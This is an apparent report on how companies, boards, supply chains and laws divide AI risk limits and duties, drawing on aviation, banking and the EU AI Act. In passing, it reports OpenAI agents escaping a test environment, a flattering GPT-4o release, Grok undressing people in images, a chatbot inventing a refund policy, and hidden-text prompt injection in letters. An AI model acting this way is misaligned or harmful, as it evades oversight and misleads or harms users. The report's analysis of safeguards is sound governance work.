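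In the 1960s, British regulators setting standards for Concorde put the chance of a severe accident at around one in a million flight hours. They estimated that about 10% of such accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and then had to divide the resulting target.

| Step | Chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Severe accident from any cause | 1 in 1 million |
| Severe accident caused by the aircraft's systems (10% of the total) | 1 in 10 million |
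| Each catastrophic failure condition (assuming 100 of them) | 1 in 1 billion |

A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, that several combinations of faults might cause. The regulators had found it onerous and rather impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results, so they assumed, without counting, that there were no more than a hundred failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the overall risk limit. The engineers working on the brakes could then do their calculations without waiting for those working on the rudder. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service.

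The FAA doesn't accept the number alone as proof of safety. It also requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is, and designers must treat any group of faults as a single fault unless they can show that the faults are independent. Independence matters because designers reach such small probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of separate faults. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed, and the main part fails once in a million hours. The chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour, but only if nothing can disable both together. Designers therefore look for common causes of failure, such as fires, leaks, lightning and maintenance errors.

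An AI product's filter may also fail at the same time as the model it checks. If the model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, users would see one in a million conversations go wrong only if the two failed independently. A filter that runs on the same model may miss the same dangerous answers the model produces, so the true figure could be close to one in 1,000. Under the FAA's rule, the company would have to count the model and the filter as one safeguard until it had evidence that they fail separately.

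Aviation also leaves some risks unquantified. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of errors by crew or maintenance staff. Complex systems can't be tested exhaustively for design mistakes, so the FAA relies on "development assurance", in which engineers specify, check and document their work, with more rigour where a malfunction would have worse consequences. Most faults in an AI model resemble design mistakes more than worn-out parts, because every copy of the model has the same fault from the first day. The aviation precedent therefore supports dividing a limit well, but gives little support for certifying that a language model fails no more than once in a billion uses.

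The British regulators also started with a rough accident rate, but there is no comparable record for severe AI failures. Their limit applies to each hour of flying, so it allows twice as many expected accidents when flying doubles, but the software company's limit is a total for the year. If the benefits assistant's traffic doubles and its error rate stays the same, it uses up its share twice as fast, and the team has to make it safer or ask the board for a larger share.

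### What US bank supervisors ask for

Banks worried about shared causes long before generative AI. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, usually known as SR 11-7. They used "model" to mean any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula for scoring loan applicants, not only AI. In its covering letter, the Federal Reserve told banks to manage risk both from individual models and "in the aggregate".

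A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* explained that aggregate risk depends on how models interact and whether they rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. A bank might check its models for mortgages, car loans and credit cards separately and find each one sound. But if all three assumed that unemployment would stay low, the bank could still lose money on all three types of lending in the same recession.

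The supervisors gave no formula for adding up these risks, but they recommended tools that work without one, including limits on how a bank uses a model. A bank that can't make a scoring model more accurate can still cap the value of the loans that depend on it. Similarly, the software company could open its benefits assistant to 20,000 people before opening it to 200,000.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance and withdrew several related documents, which Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes assessing risk "both individually and in aggregate" as sound practice, with nearly the same list of shared causes. But the agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a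 bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A more important change for AI is in a footnote, where the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is new and changing quickly. They leave banks to choose suitable controls for it through their general risk management. The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as a system that learns to predict loan defaults.

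In November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework covers "super intelligence", meaning AI, and applies mostly to generative and agentic AI. It advises examiners to give more weight to what an AI agent could do if it failed, and how freely it can act, than to how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This principle is useful for any board that divides a limit unequally among its products.

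The OCC does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI or to add up their AI risks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks. The OCC wants banks to count AI's contribution within the risk categories they already use, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. This makes some sense because a customer who wrongly loses a loan suffers the same harm whether AI or a clerk made the mistake. But one faulty model could add a little risk to each category and look unimportant in all of them. A bank with forty generative AI products on one model would have to decide for itself to look across the categories.

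### Can anyone give severe AI risks a credible probability?

The discussion so far assumes that a product's risk can be quantified, which many researchers doubt. McGee (2024) reviewed earlier work in *Approaching Emergent Risks* and concluded that approaches based on quantifying and anticipating AI risks are inherently flawed, because the risks are uncertain and still emerging. The available quantitative methods seldom worked outside narrow settings, and McGee cited a proposal for more qualitative and responsive risk management. Most of the research behind this view is older than today's general-purpose models, but those models have probably made risks harder to quantify, since people use them for far more purposes.

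Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, make the most developed case for using numbers. Eight of the nine authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes this kind of risk management. They accept much of the objection, agreeing that AI has little accident history, that outsiders often can't examine the models, and that even developers can't fully explain how a model works.

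One approach is to estimate the steps that lead to a harm as well as the harm itself. In this approach, called risk modelling, analysts first build scenarios that trace each step from the source of a danger to the damage, then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. Estimates made without scenarios may leave out important dangers. A board also needs the estimates to compare scenarios and decide what a control is worth.

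Suppose the software company worries that someone will use one of its products to attack a water company. An attempt causes harm only if the attacker gets round the safeguards, the model gives help that makes a real difference, and the attack succeeds. Experts estimate the probability of each step at between 1% and 10%. Multiplying the three gives a probability of harm per attempt of between one in a million and one in a thousand. If there is one attempt a year, the product's limit of one in 4,000 lies inside that range, so, as the sceptics object, the experts can't tell the board whether the product meets it.

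Monte Carlo simulation extends the calculation by drawing a random value from each range many thousands of times. If the draws are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 4% of the results exceed the limit. But experts who are too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about all of them, and if the three values always rise and fall together, 20% of the results exceed the limit. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on AI risk tends to neglect such dependencies. They recommend structured interviews with experts with a track record of accuracy, and open reporting of the uncertainty.

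Even such a rough model can help with some decisions. If a control halves the attacker's chance of getting round the safeguards and the other steps stay the same, it halves the risk of the whole scenario, wherever in the range the true value lies. The experts can also see which step they disagree about most and test that one next. However, a director may remember "4%" and forget that it came from three guesses. A good remedy, from the FDIC's old guidance, is to report a range of results to avoid spurious precision.

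The sceptics are right that nobody can currently show that a product's chance of a severe failure is below 0.025% a year, and a board would be wrong to approve a release because of such a figure. But the board still has reason to use numbers. Without them, it would still be accepting some level of risk, and its members might have very different levels in mind.

Even industries with much better data than AI has combine probabilities with firm guarantees about particular events. Touzet and colleagues found this in all five they examined: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They think AI should do the same, but that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about models whose inner workings they don't understand. They call for research into AI that can be proved safe.

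A company can give some guarantees about a product sooner than about its model. If the benefits assistant has no password for the payments system, it can't stop anyone's payments, however strangely the model behaves. This guarantee depends on ordinary software and access rules, which engineers understand far better than they understand the model. Such rules are harder to write for an agent that needs to run code and use the internet, and OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to contain them.

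### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Frontier AI companies have mostly avoided the problem by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for example in hacking, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. These thresholds are practical because developers can test for an ability before release and don't have to guess how many criminals will try to use it.

Capability scores measure a source of risk, not the risk itself. Touzet and colleagues describe them as inputs to a risk model and say that people too often treat them as its result. A score contains no information about who might attack, which targets they would choose or what else they would need. It also stays the same when the number of users rises from a thousand to a hundred million. It is an imperfect measure even of ability, because success on a benchmark usually depends on several abilities at once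 and the score leaves out whatever a product's tools add.

A threshold is easier to defend if the developer works it out from a risk limit. Suppose experts expect 20 serious attempts a year at some kind of attack, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. That is a yearly risk of 0.02%. If the developer decides that its model may add no more than another 0.02 percentage points, the threshold is the point at which the model's help would double an attacker's chance of success. Testers can look for that point by comparing how people with and without the model perform on a harmless task of similar difficulty. Every number here is open to dispute, and the model might also tempt more people to try, but critics can see which assumption they are disputing and how much risk the developer has accepted, which a test score alone would not show.

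Thresholds also can't be added together. If forty products each score below the danger level for hacking, summing their scores would not give the company's total risk. The same difficulty arises between companies. If five developers each accepted a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and their failures were independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.9%, and no single board would be responsible for that combined risk. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare developers' audited risk estimates with a tolerance set in advance for society. Regulators would then have to divide that tolerance among companies, much as a board divides its company's limit among products.

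## Who should carry out each task, inside a company and along the supply chain?

Once a board has divided its risk limit among forty products, the product teams are well placed to keep each product within its share because they know their own software best. Someone else should check whether they have succeeded, since a team that reports a problem may have to delay its own release.

Companies in finance, aviation and many other industries separate these jobs using the three lines of defence framework. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would do what if an AI company adopted the framework.

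### The three lines and the board

The first line is the people who build and run the products, and they own the risks. Schuett would give responsibility for these risks to the manager of each AI product at a large technology company, and to the senior researcher in charge of each project at a research laboratory. Responsibility then rises through the managers above them to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between several executives, because each may then feel less responsible.

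The second line consists of specialists in risk, law and compliance. They write policies, train staff and give advice. They also monitor how well the product teams manage risk and challenge them when they do it badly. A chief risk officer is accountable for the whole process.

Internal audit is the third line. These auditors work for the company but are independent of its managers, and they check the work of both the product teams and the specialists. They can also hire outsiders, such as a red team that attacks a model to look for problems everyone else has missed.

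A company's board delegates AI risk management to its managers and oversees internal audit. The board can replace the chief executive or block a partnership, but many directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Internal auditors therefore report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

At the software company that bought Larkfield, the product manager of the benefits assistant is in the first line. The head of quality is harder to place. Schuett puts a legal team in the second line if it only gives advice, and in the first if it can make decisions. The head of quality gives advice but can also block a release, so someone else should check how she uses that power.

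An internal auditor would normally check the records rather than attack the assistant again. He might pick 20 past releases at random and look for the record of an independent test of each. If one release in ten had not been independently tested, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one. He would also read the chief executive's written reasons for overruling the head of quality.

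### What can go wrong with three lines

Most known weaknesses were found in other industries, especially banking. Schuett cites earlier research that identified four. People in the first line often gain more from profits than from caution. The specialists can work so closely with the first line that they adopt its attitudes, or they may know too little to challenge it. The quality of internal audit depends on the individual auditors. Critics also say that the arrangement is slow and expensive, and that everybody may assume somebody else has dealt with a problem.

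The lack of expertise is probably worse in AI than in banking, because the people who best understand a new model are usually the ones who built it. The specialists may also see only what the product teams choose to show them, without realising it. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026, the leaders handling the response didn't know what colleagues had seen in May. An extra layer of oversight would have helped only if somebody had passed that information on.

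Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for internal audit at the leading AI companies but accepts that it slows work down and that senior managers can capture it. In other industries, people often complain that auditors arrive too late or side with managers. Schuett attributes such failures to how companies set up internal audit and the people they choose. This explanation may well be right, but it makes the value of internal audit hard to test, because supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation.

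There is little evidence on whether the three lines reduce risk. Schuett found no good study of the question, although 75% of respondents to a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries reported that their organisation used the arrangement. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. But the survey was small and measured perceptions, and AI companies differ from most multinationals in how much of their work is research.

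In 2022, neither the big technology companies nor the AI laboratories seemed to have adopted the three lines of defence model. The big companies had internal auditors who often neglected AI's risks to society, while the laboratories usually had no internal auditors. Schuett therefore recommended that the big companies' auditors also cover AI and that each laboratory appoint at least one auditor.

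### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

Europe has since included a very similar division of work in a code that AI companies can sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Commitment 8 in that chapter covers responsibility for "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers such as major accidents or losing control of a model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only this chapter.

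The Code names four responsibilities, which closely match the three lines and the board.

| Responsibility | Closest match | Who would normally have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or an independent body |
| Ownership | First line | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Second line | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or products |
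| Assurance | Third line | A head of internal audit or similar, with a supporting team and outside auditors where appropriate |

A company that follows all four rows is presumed to have divided its responsibilities properly. It may choose another arrangement if it shows that the alternative works equally well. Smaller companies can give oversight to a single board member, and their boards can review the process themselves from time to time.

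The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) concentrates on this division of responsibilities because it is the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. The report interprets the Code by its wording, the surrounding text, related law and its purpose. It also applies two principles of EU law, proportionality (a burden should be no heavier than its aim requires) and *effet utile* (a rule should have a practical effect). It then compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries, sets priorities for putting each part into effect, and adds a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities.

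These methods can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a small developer wants its head of research to monitor systemic risk as well. The Code forbids this combination for large companies but doesn't repeat the ban in its sentence about small ones, so the literal wording might allow it. Proportionality might too, if the company has only three executives. But the purpose of monitoring is to have someone other than the risk-taker review the risk, and the head of research would be reviewing risks she had taken herself. A cautious company would give the job to its finance director and pay for technical advice.

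Companies also have to describe the division of responsibilities in their safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they manage severe risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has a section for this. Real companies have often left the division vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. No company scored above 25% except Anthropic, which scored 75% because it had a "Responsible Scaling Officer" who approved decisions on training and release.

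The same evaluation found that reporting to senior management and boards ranged from structured reports to none. At Amazon, which scored 50%, testers report any result above a critical threshold to the chief security officer, a lawyer and the senior vice-president for model development. The vice-president needs to know because they may have to stop the project, but that is also a reason to tell the board directly. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company may have a risk officer whom its framework doesn't mention.

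#### Resources and risk culture

Under Commitment 8, the board and executives have to make sure that the people responsible for a task have enough staff, money, information and computing power to carry it out. A bank's risk officer rarely has to worry about computing power, but at an AI company a check such as OpenAI's new monitoring may not happen without it. If the risk officer has to ask the head of research for computing power, the head of research can effectively veto the monitoring by refusing.

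Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture, in which people take a balanced approach to risk and feel able to object. The Code lists some possible signs of such a culture: leaders explain the safety framework to staff, anonymous surveys show that people are comfortable raising concerns, managers act on reports, and nobody suffers for giving the authorities information about systemic risks.

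Even a company with a good culture needs rules for handling the concerns people raise. The testers who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o voiced them, but OpenAI released the model anyway. An anonymous survey of those testers might still have found a healthy culture.

### Engineering managers and tasks that nobody owns

Even if a company fills every role in Commitment 8, its engineers may not know whether they are allowed to switch off a misbehaving agent. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that most guidance on AI risk leaves out the engineering managers who settle such questions. Policy frameworks, including NIST's, set goals for the organisation, and technical guides list the ways an attacker might get in. Neither covers whom a manager should call about a fault or who may undo a change.

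In ordinary software, the team that owns a component is responsible for its faults, alarms go off when errors become frequent, and tests cover likely situations. These are good practices, but they depend on the same input giving the same output, changes arriving as recorded releases, and every action being traceable to a piece of code and its owner. An AI agent can cause harm without triggering an error, and its behaviour can change when the supplier updates the model, even if the team that runs the agent has changed nothing.

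Iyer describes several resulting gaps. An incident may have no clear owner, or several teams may be unable to work out which of them caused it. Sometimes an alarm works but reaches people who have no authority to act.

Gaps between teams are the hardest to see. Suppose Larkfield's benefits assistant estimates that a claimant earns £900 a month, and the form-filling helper enters this as her declared income. The estimate was reasonable and the form is complete, so both teams' tests pass, but the claimant may sign a false declaration. When she complains, each team can show that its product worked as intended. If Larkfield then restores an older version of the assistant, the forms already sent will still be wrong, and there may be no team responsible for correcting them.

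Something similar happened on a national scale in Australia's Robodebt scheme. An automated system treated estimates based on people's average income as their actual income for each fortnight, and raised about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts. The estimates came from simple arithmetic, not AI. Iyer uses the case because the mistake occurred when one part of the process passed a rough figure to another that treated it as exact.

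Iyer recommends naming an owner for each connection between teams, for what each tool is supposed to do, and for the whole chain of actions an agent takes. Alarms should respond to what an agent did as well as to errors. Managers should also decide in advance who will correct other teams' records after a faulty version is released. At Larkfield, the manager of the form-filling helper could own the handover of income figures, with the power to refuse any that the claimant hasn't confirmed.

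Iyer's argument is more convincing than the numbers behind it. Iyer used fixed rules to score how well imaginary teams were covered against a set of failures. Teams running AI agents were poorly covered against five failures, while teams with ordinary software or a mixture had no such gaps. Giving the agent teams clear owners closed all five gaps. But the model was built on the assumption that these teams lack owners, which largely guaranteed this result, and Iyer reports that the main result fails without that assumption. Iyer also didn't score the ordinary software teams on failures that only agents can cause. Three senior engineering managers recognised nearly all the scenarios, which supports using the list to look for gaps but doesn't show how common the gaps are.

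### What outside auditors examine

Internal auditors know the company well and can see its secret projects, but their careers depend on the company, so outside auditors are freer to criticise it. Schuett warns that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and that an audit usually covers only one moment. Schuett therefore wants companies to have both kinds of auditor and to coordinate their work.

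An outside audit can cover any of the three levels. In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Jakob Mökander and colleagues distinguish governance audits of the company that develops a model, model audits before release, and application audits of the products built on it. They intended each kind to inform the others.

Each type of audit needs different evidence. A governance auditor would read board minutes, interview staff and ask for examples of work that somebody stopped. A model auditor needs access to the model and the developer's test results. An application auditor reviewing Larkfield's assistant would want its conversation logs, complaints and records of successful attacks. Testing the model would not show that Larkfield's complaints go to an inbox nobody reads, and a company that keeps excellent board minutes might still have missed a dangerous ability in its model.

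Audits at the same level can also have different aims. A compliance audit checks the company's work against a law or standard, whereas a risk audit looks for dangers that nobody has listed. A buyer who sees the word "audited" should ask what the auditors examined and what they were trying to find out.

METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI but not the company's safeguards. Miles Brundage and colleagues want audits to examine technical systems and company practices together. Their paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that nobody can currently confirm whether AI companies' safety and security claims are accurate. Outsiders have to take a company's word or rely on weak signals, such as assessments based on very little information or how trustworthy its leaders seem.

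The proposal grades audits by how much assurance they give. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI as a whole and the more demanding AAL-2 for the leading companies. The technology for the higher levels isn't ready, and there are too few auditors and no settled way to ensure their quality. The proposal mainly covers companies that keep their model weights private. It isn't meant to provide audits for firms like Larkfield, whose customers need to know about a particular product.

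An auditor's independence also depends partly on who decides what the auditor examines. Under the EU Code, an independent outsider must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must not control the outsider's conclusions. But if the company chooses the dates an investigation covers, as OpenAI did for METR, the investigator can reach any conclusion the evidence supports and still miss something that happened a month earlier.

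### Sharing tasks between suppliers and deployers

No executive has authority over the whole supply chain, so companies need another way to divide the work. In their Berkeley profile, Barrett and colleagues propose that an organisation should take on a risk management task if it has enough information and ability to do something useful about the risk, or could develop the ability. It should also take on the task if its information or ability is substantially greater than anyone else's in the chain.

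If two organisations both have enough ability to help with a task, both should act, not just the one that is better at it. The best-placed organisation should try even if it can't solve the whole problem. Having the opportunity to develop an ability also makes a company responsible, so it can't avoid a task by choosing not to learn about it.

In the benefits assistant's supply chain, the supplier makes the model, Larkfield builds the assistant, and a council deploys it for residents. The table shows how these three organisations might apply the rule to five tasks.

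| Task | Supplier | Larkfield | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop hidden instructions in letters | Train the model to ignore them | Remove invisible text | Pass on suspicious letters |
| Catch a swindler who attacks many businesses | Search for the same wording across customers | Block his account and report what he tried | Warn residents |
| Keep payment rates up to date | Nothing useful to add | Update the official guidance and test the answers | Supply local rules |
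| Give safe answers in Bengali | Test the model's refusals | Test questions about benefits | Ask Bengali-speaking advisers to check answers |
| Put right a wrong answer | Help to find the cause | Identify everyone who received it | Contact claimants and correct their claims |

Catching the swindler shows why information matters. Suppose he tries his trick three times on each of 500 businesses. Larkfield sees three strange messages among thousands and may ignore them, but the supplier can see all 1,500. But Larkfield knows which letter the messages came from, and only the council can tell its residents not to trust that letter.

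The rule is harder to apply when the organisations disagree. Barrett and colleagues leave room for argument about what counts as "substantially" greater, and their profile is voluntary, so no authority can settle a dispute. A company may also be able to do a task but have little reason to do it. Larkfield should therefore write the division of tasks into its contracts, including who pays. It may struggle to get good terms from a supplier with thousands of other customers, but it can at least find out which tasks the supplier refuses, then do them itself or choose another model.

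In the jurisdictions with substantial legislation on general-purpose AI, the duty to assess systemic risk falls mostly on the model's provider, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Deployers can still be liable for what their products do. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot invented, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

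### What information must pass in each direction?

Each organisation can do its tasks only if the others tell it what they know. The table lists what Larkfield and its supplier most need from each other.

| Information | Who sends it | What the other can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities and languages tested, and known weaknesses | Supplier | Decide where to test the product hardest |
| Advance notice of a new version or a changed safeguard | Supplier | Repeat old attacks before switching |
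| Date when the model will retire | Supplier | Test a replacement in time |
| Attacks found at other customers | Supplier | Check whether they work on the assistant |
| What the assistant does, and which tools it can use | Larkfield | Judge whether the model's tests cover this use |
| Exact wording of successful attacks | Larkfield | Repair the model for everyone |
| Incidents and near misses | Larkfield | Look for the same failure elsewhere |

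The EU Code covers some of this. Companies that sign its Transparency chapter keep up-to-date documentation of their general-purpose models for businesses that want to build on them. They store it for at least ten years and downstream users can request it, as *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, so Larkfield has to ask for it. Up-to-date documentation doesn't guarantee that Larkfield hears about a change before it takes effect. Iyer cites research that measured changes in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, when OpenAI gave no clear account of its updates. A contract that requires two weeks' notice of changes would probably be more useful to Larkfield than a longer document.

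Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter also promise to make it easier for downstream businesses and users to report serious incidents. A letter with white text that fooled the assistant in a test wouldn't qualify as serious, so Larkfield and the supplier need a channel for smaller problems. Somebody at the supplier also has to read the messages and reply, or customers will stop sending them.

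Companies should limit who sees some information. Larkfield can send the supplier an invented letter that reproduces the attack instead of real claimants' letters. Barrett and colleagues think developers can leave details of security weaknesses out of public documents, especially if auditors or organisations that share security information can see them. By the same reasoning, a supplier could tell its customers about an unrepaired weakness in confidence, though each additional customer it tells makes a leak more likely.

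The greatest difficulty often comes when somebody challenges a decision months later. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Suppose a claimant complains in March about advice from the previous November. The council has her complaint, Larkfield may have the assistant's instructions and the guidance it retrieved, and the supplier knows which version of the model was running. Unless Larkfield stored these details together at the time, it may be impossible to reconstruct the answer. The council should ask for such records, and the right to see them, before it signs the contract. It also has to agree when to delete them, because they contain people's private details.

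### How open weights change the division of work

When a supplier publishes a model's weights, it loses much of the information and control that were the reason for assigning it tasks. It may not know who has a copy, and it can't watch for misuse on other people's computers. If it repairs a weakness, each user has to choose to install the new version. Under the Berkeley rule, monitoring, blocking abusive users and installing repairs then fall mainly to whoever runs each copy.

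In return, Larkfield would have a downloaded model that doesn't change until Larkfield changes it, so old test results would stay valid for longer and no supplier could retire it. Larkfield could also inspect the model and retrain it, but retraining can weaken the safeguards, and the supplier's tests would no longer apply to the retrained model. A firm with 60 staff might find this too much work and rent the same open model from a hosting company. The host could look for misuse across its many customers, much as the original supplier would have done, although it might know little about how the model was trained.

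The supplier should do its remaining tasks before publication, while it still has the only copy of the model. It should test what people could do with the model after removing the safeguards, and publish the results and known weaknesses for users it will have no contact with. The EU Code's documentation commitment doesn't cover free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk, so Larkfield might receive less information about an open model even though it has more to do. Larkfield should therefore check what the developer has published before choosing an open model.

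The Berkeley rule also assumes that organisations are willing to manage risk. A criminal who downloads a model and strips out its safeguards has the information and ability to manage the risk, but he won't monitor himself, so the supplier has to consider people like him before it publishes the weights.

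## Do laws regulate the model, the product or the company?

The Berkeley rule for dividing tasks is voluntary, so a supplier that ignores it faces no penalty. A law can impose penalties, but legislators first have to decide what should trigger a duty, which could be a model's abilities, a product's use or a company's size. The EU AI Act relies mostly on the first two, while California and New York combine a test of the model with a test of the company.

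AI laws always place duties on an organisation, because a model cannot be fined. When lawyers talk about regulating a model, they mean requiring a company to test, document or protect it.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

Suppose a Dutch city buys Larkfield's benefits assistant and uses it to help decide who qualifies for support. In the Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops a model or product and supplies it under its own name, and a "deployer" is one that uses a product in its work. Larkfield's supplier is the provider of the model, Larkfield is the provider of the product, and the city is the deployer.

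The supplier's duties begin with Article 53, which covers every general-purpose model on the EU market. The supplier must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give businesses like Larkfield enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for businesses unless the model poses systemic risk.

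The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could have large effects across the EU, and could spread through the supply chain. It presumes that a model is this capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must then test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. An out-of-date payment rate in Larkfield's assistant isn't a systemic risk under this definition, even though it could hurt many people in one city.

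A product becomes high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The Act's list also includes tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so the city's assistant would probably be high-risk. At the pharmacy chain, the tool that screens job applicants is high-risk, but the assistant that answers questions about ibuprofen probably isn't, unless it counts as a medical device.

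Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk product to manage the product's risks throughout its life. Larkfield would have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It would remove risks through design where it could, add controls for those that remained, and give the city the information it needed. It would also have to test the assistant before selling it, using measures and probability thresholds it had set in advance, and judge that the residual risk was acceptable, both for each hazard and for the product as a whole. The Act sets no number for "acceptable", so somebody at Larkfield has to choose one. Article 9 covers only risks that Larkfield can reasonably reduce through the product's design or the information it supplies. This is fairly close to the Berkeley idea that a task should go to whoever can usefully act on it.

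Article 17 regulates the organisation by requiring the provider to have a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping, incidents and changes to the product. The system must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each. Small firms may have simpler systems if they maintain the same level of protection. A company with forty high-risk products could use one quality management system for all of them, but the test of acceptable residual risk applies to each product separately and does not limit their combined risk.

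Under Article 26, the city must follow Larkfield's instructions, give trained people the authority to oversee the assistant, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If the city has reason to think the assistant is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the assistant and tell Larkfield and the authorities. It must also tell claimants that it uses AI to help make decisions about them.

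Article 27 requires the city to assess how the assistant could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. According to VDE, a German technology association, this duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for credit checks or to price life and health insurance. If the city puts its own name on the assistant or substantially changes it, it can also take on the provider's duties.

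| Article | Who must act | Level | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Provider of any general-purpose model | Model | Document the model and inform downstream businesses | 2 August 2025 |
| 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Model | Test, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, protect the model | 2 August 2025 |
| 9 | Provider of a high-risk product | Product | Manage risks from design to operation | 2 December 2027 |
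| 17 | Provider of a high-risk product | Organisation | Run a quality management system | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk product | Product in use | Oversee, monitor, keep logs, suspend if dangerous | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Public bodies and some other deployers | Product in use | Assess effects on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

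### What the EU postponed and what it can already enforce

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to its preamble, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the law did not defer any duties for general-purpose models.

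For nearly all of 2027, therefore, the supplier will have legal duties for the model inside Larkfield's assistant, while Larkfield won't yet have Article 9 duties for the assistant itself. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the postponement doesn't cover providers whose products interact directly with people, so Larkfield must already make sure that claimants know they are dealing with AI.

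Since 2 December 2026, the same amending law has also banned companies from supplying AI products intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual images of children. The ban extends to other products if people could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with them and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a product to make such images.

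This ban applies to the product, but its preamble lists safeguards at every level. Developers can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, and filter the product's outputs, while the company can look for abuse and act on complaints. The preamble adds that the ban shouldn't stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images. Under these rules, a company like xAI, whose Grok chatbot undressed people in photographs, could keep an image model with that ability but couldn't offer it to the public without proper safeguards.

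The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

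The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream businesses, so Larkfield can now contact the Office if its supplier won't provide the documentation.

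The Commission can act against a model, but a company can decide to release one without the Commission's permission. The Commission can look at the evidence afterwards.

### One framework for the company, one report for each model

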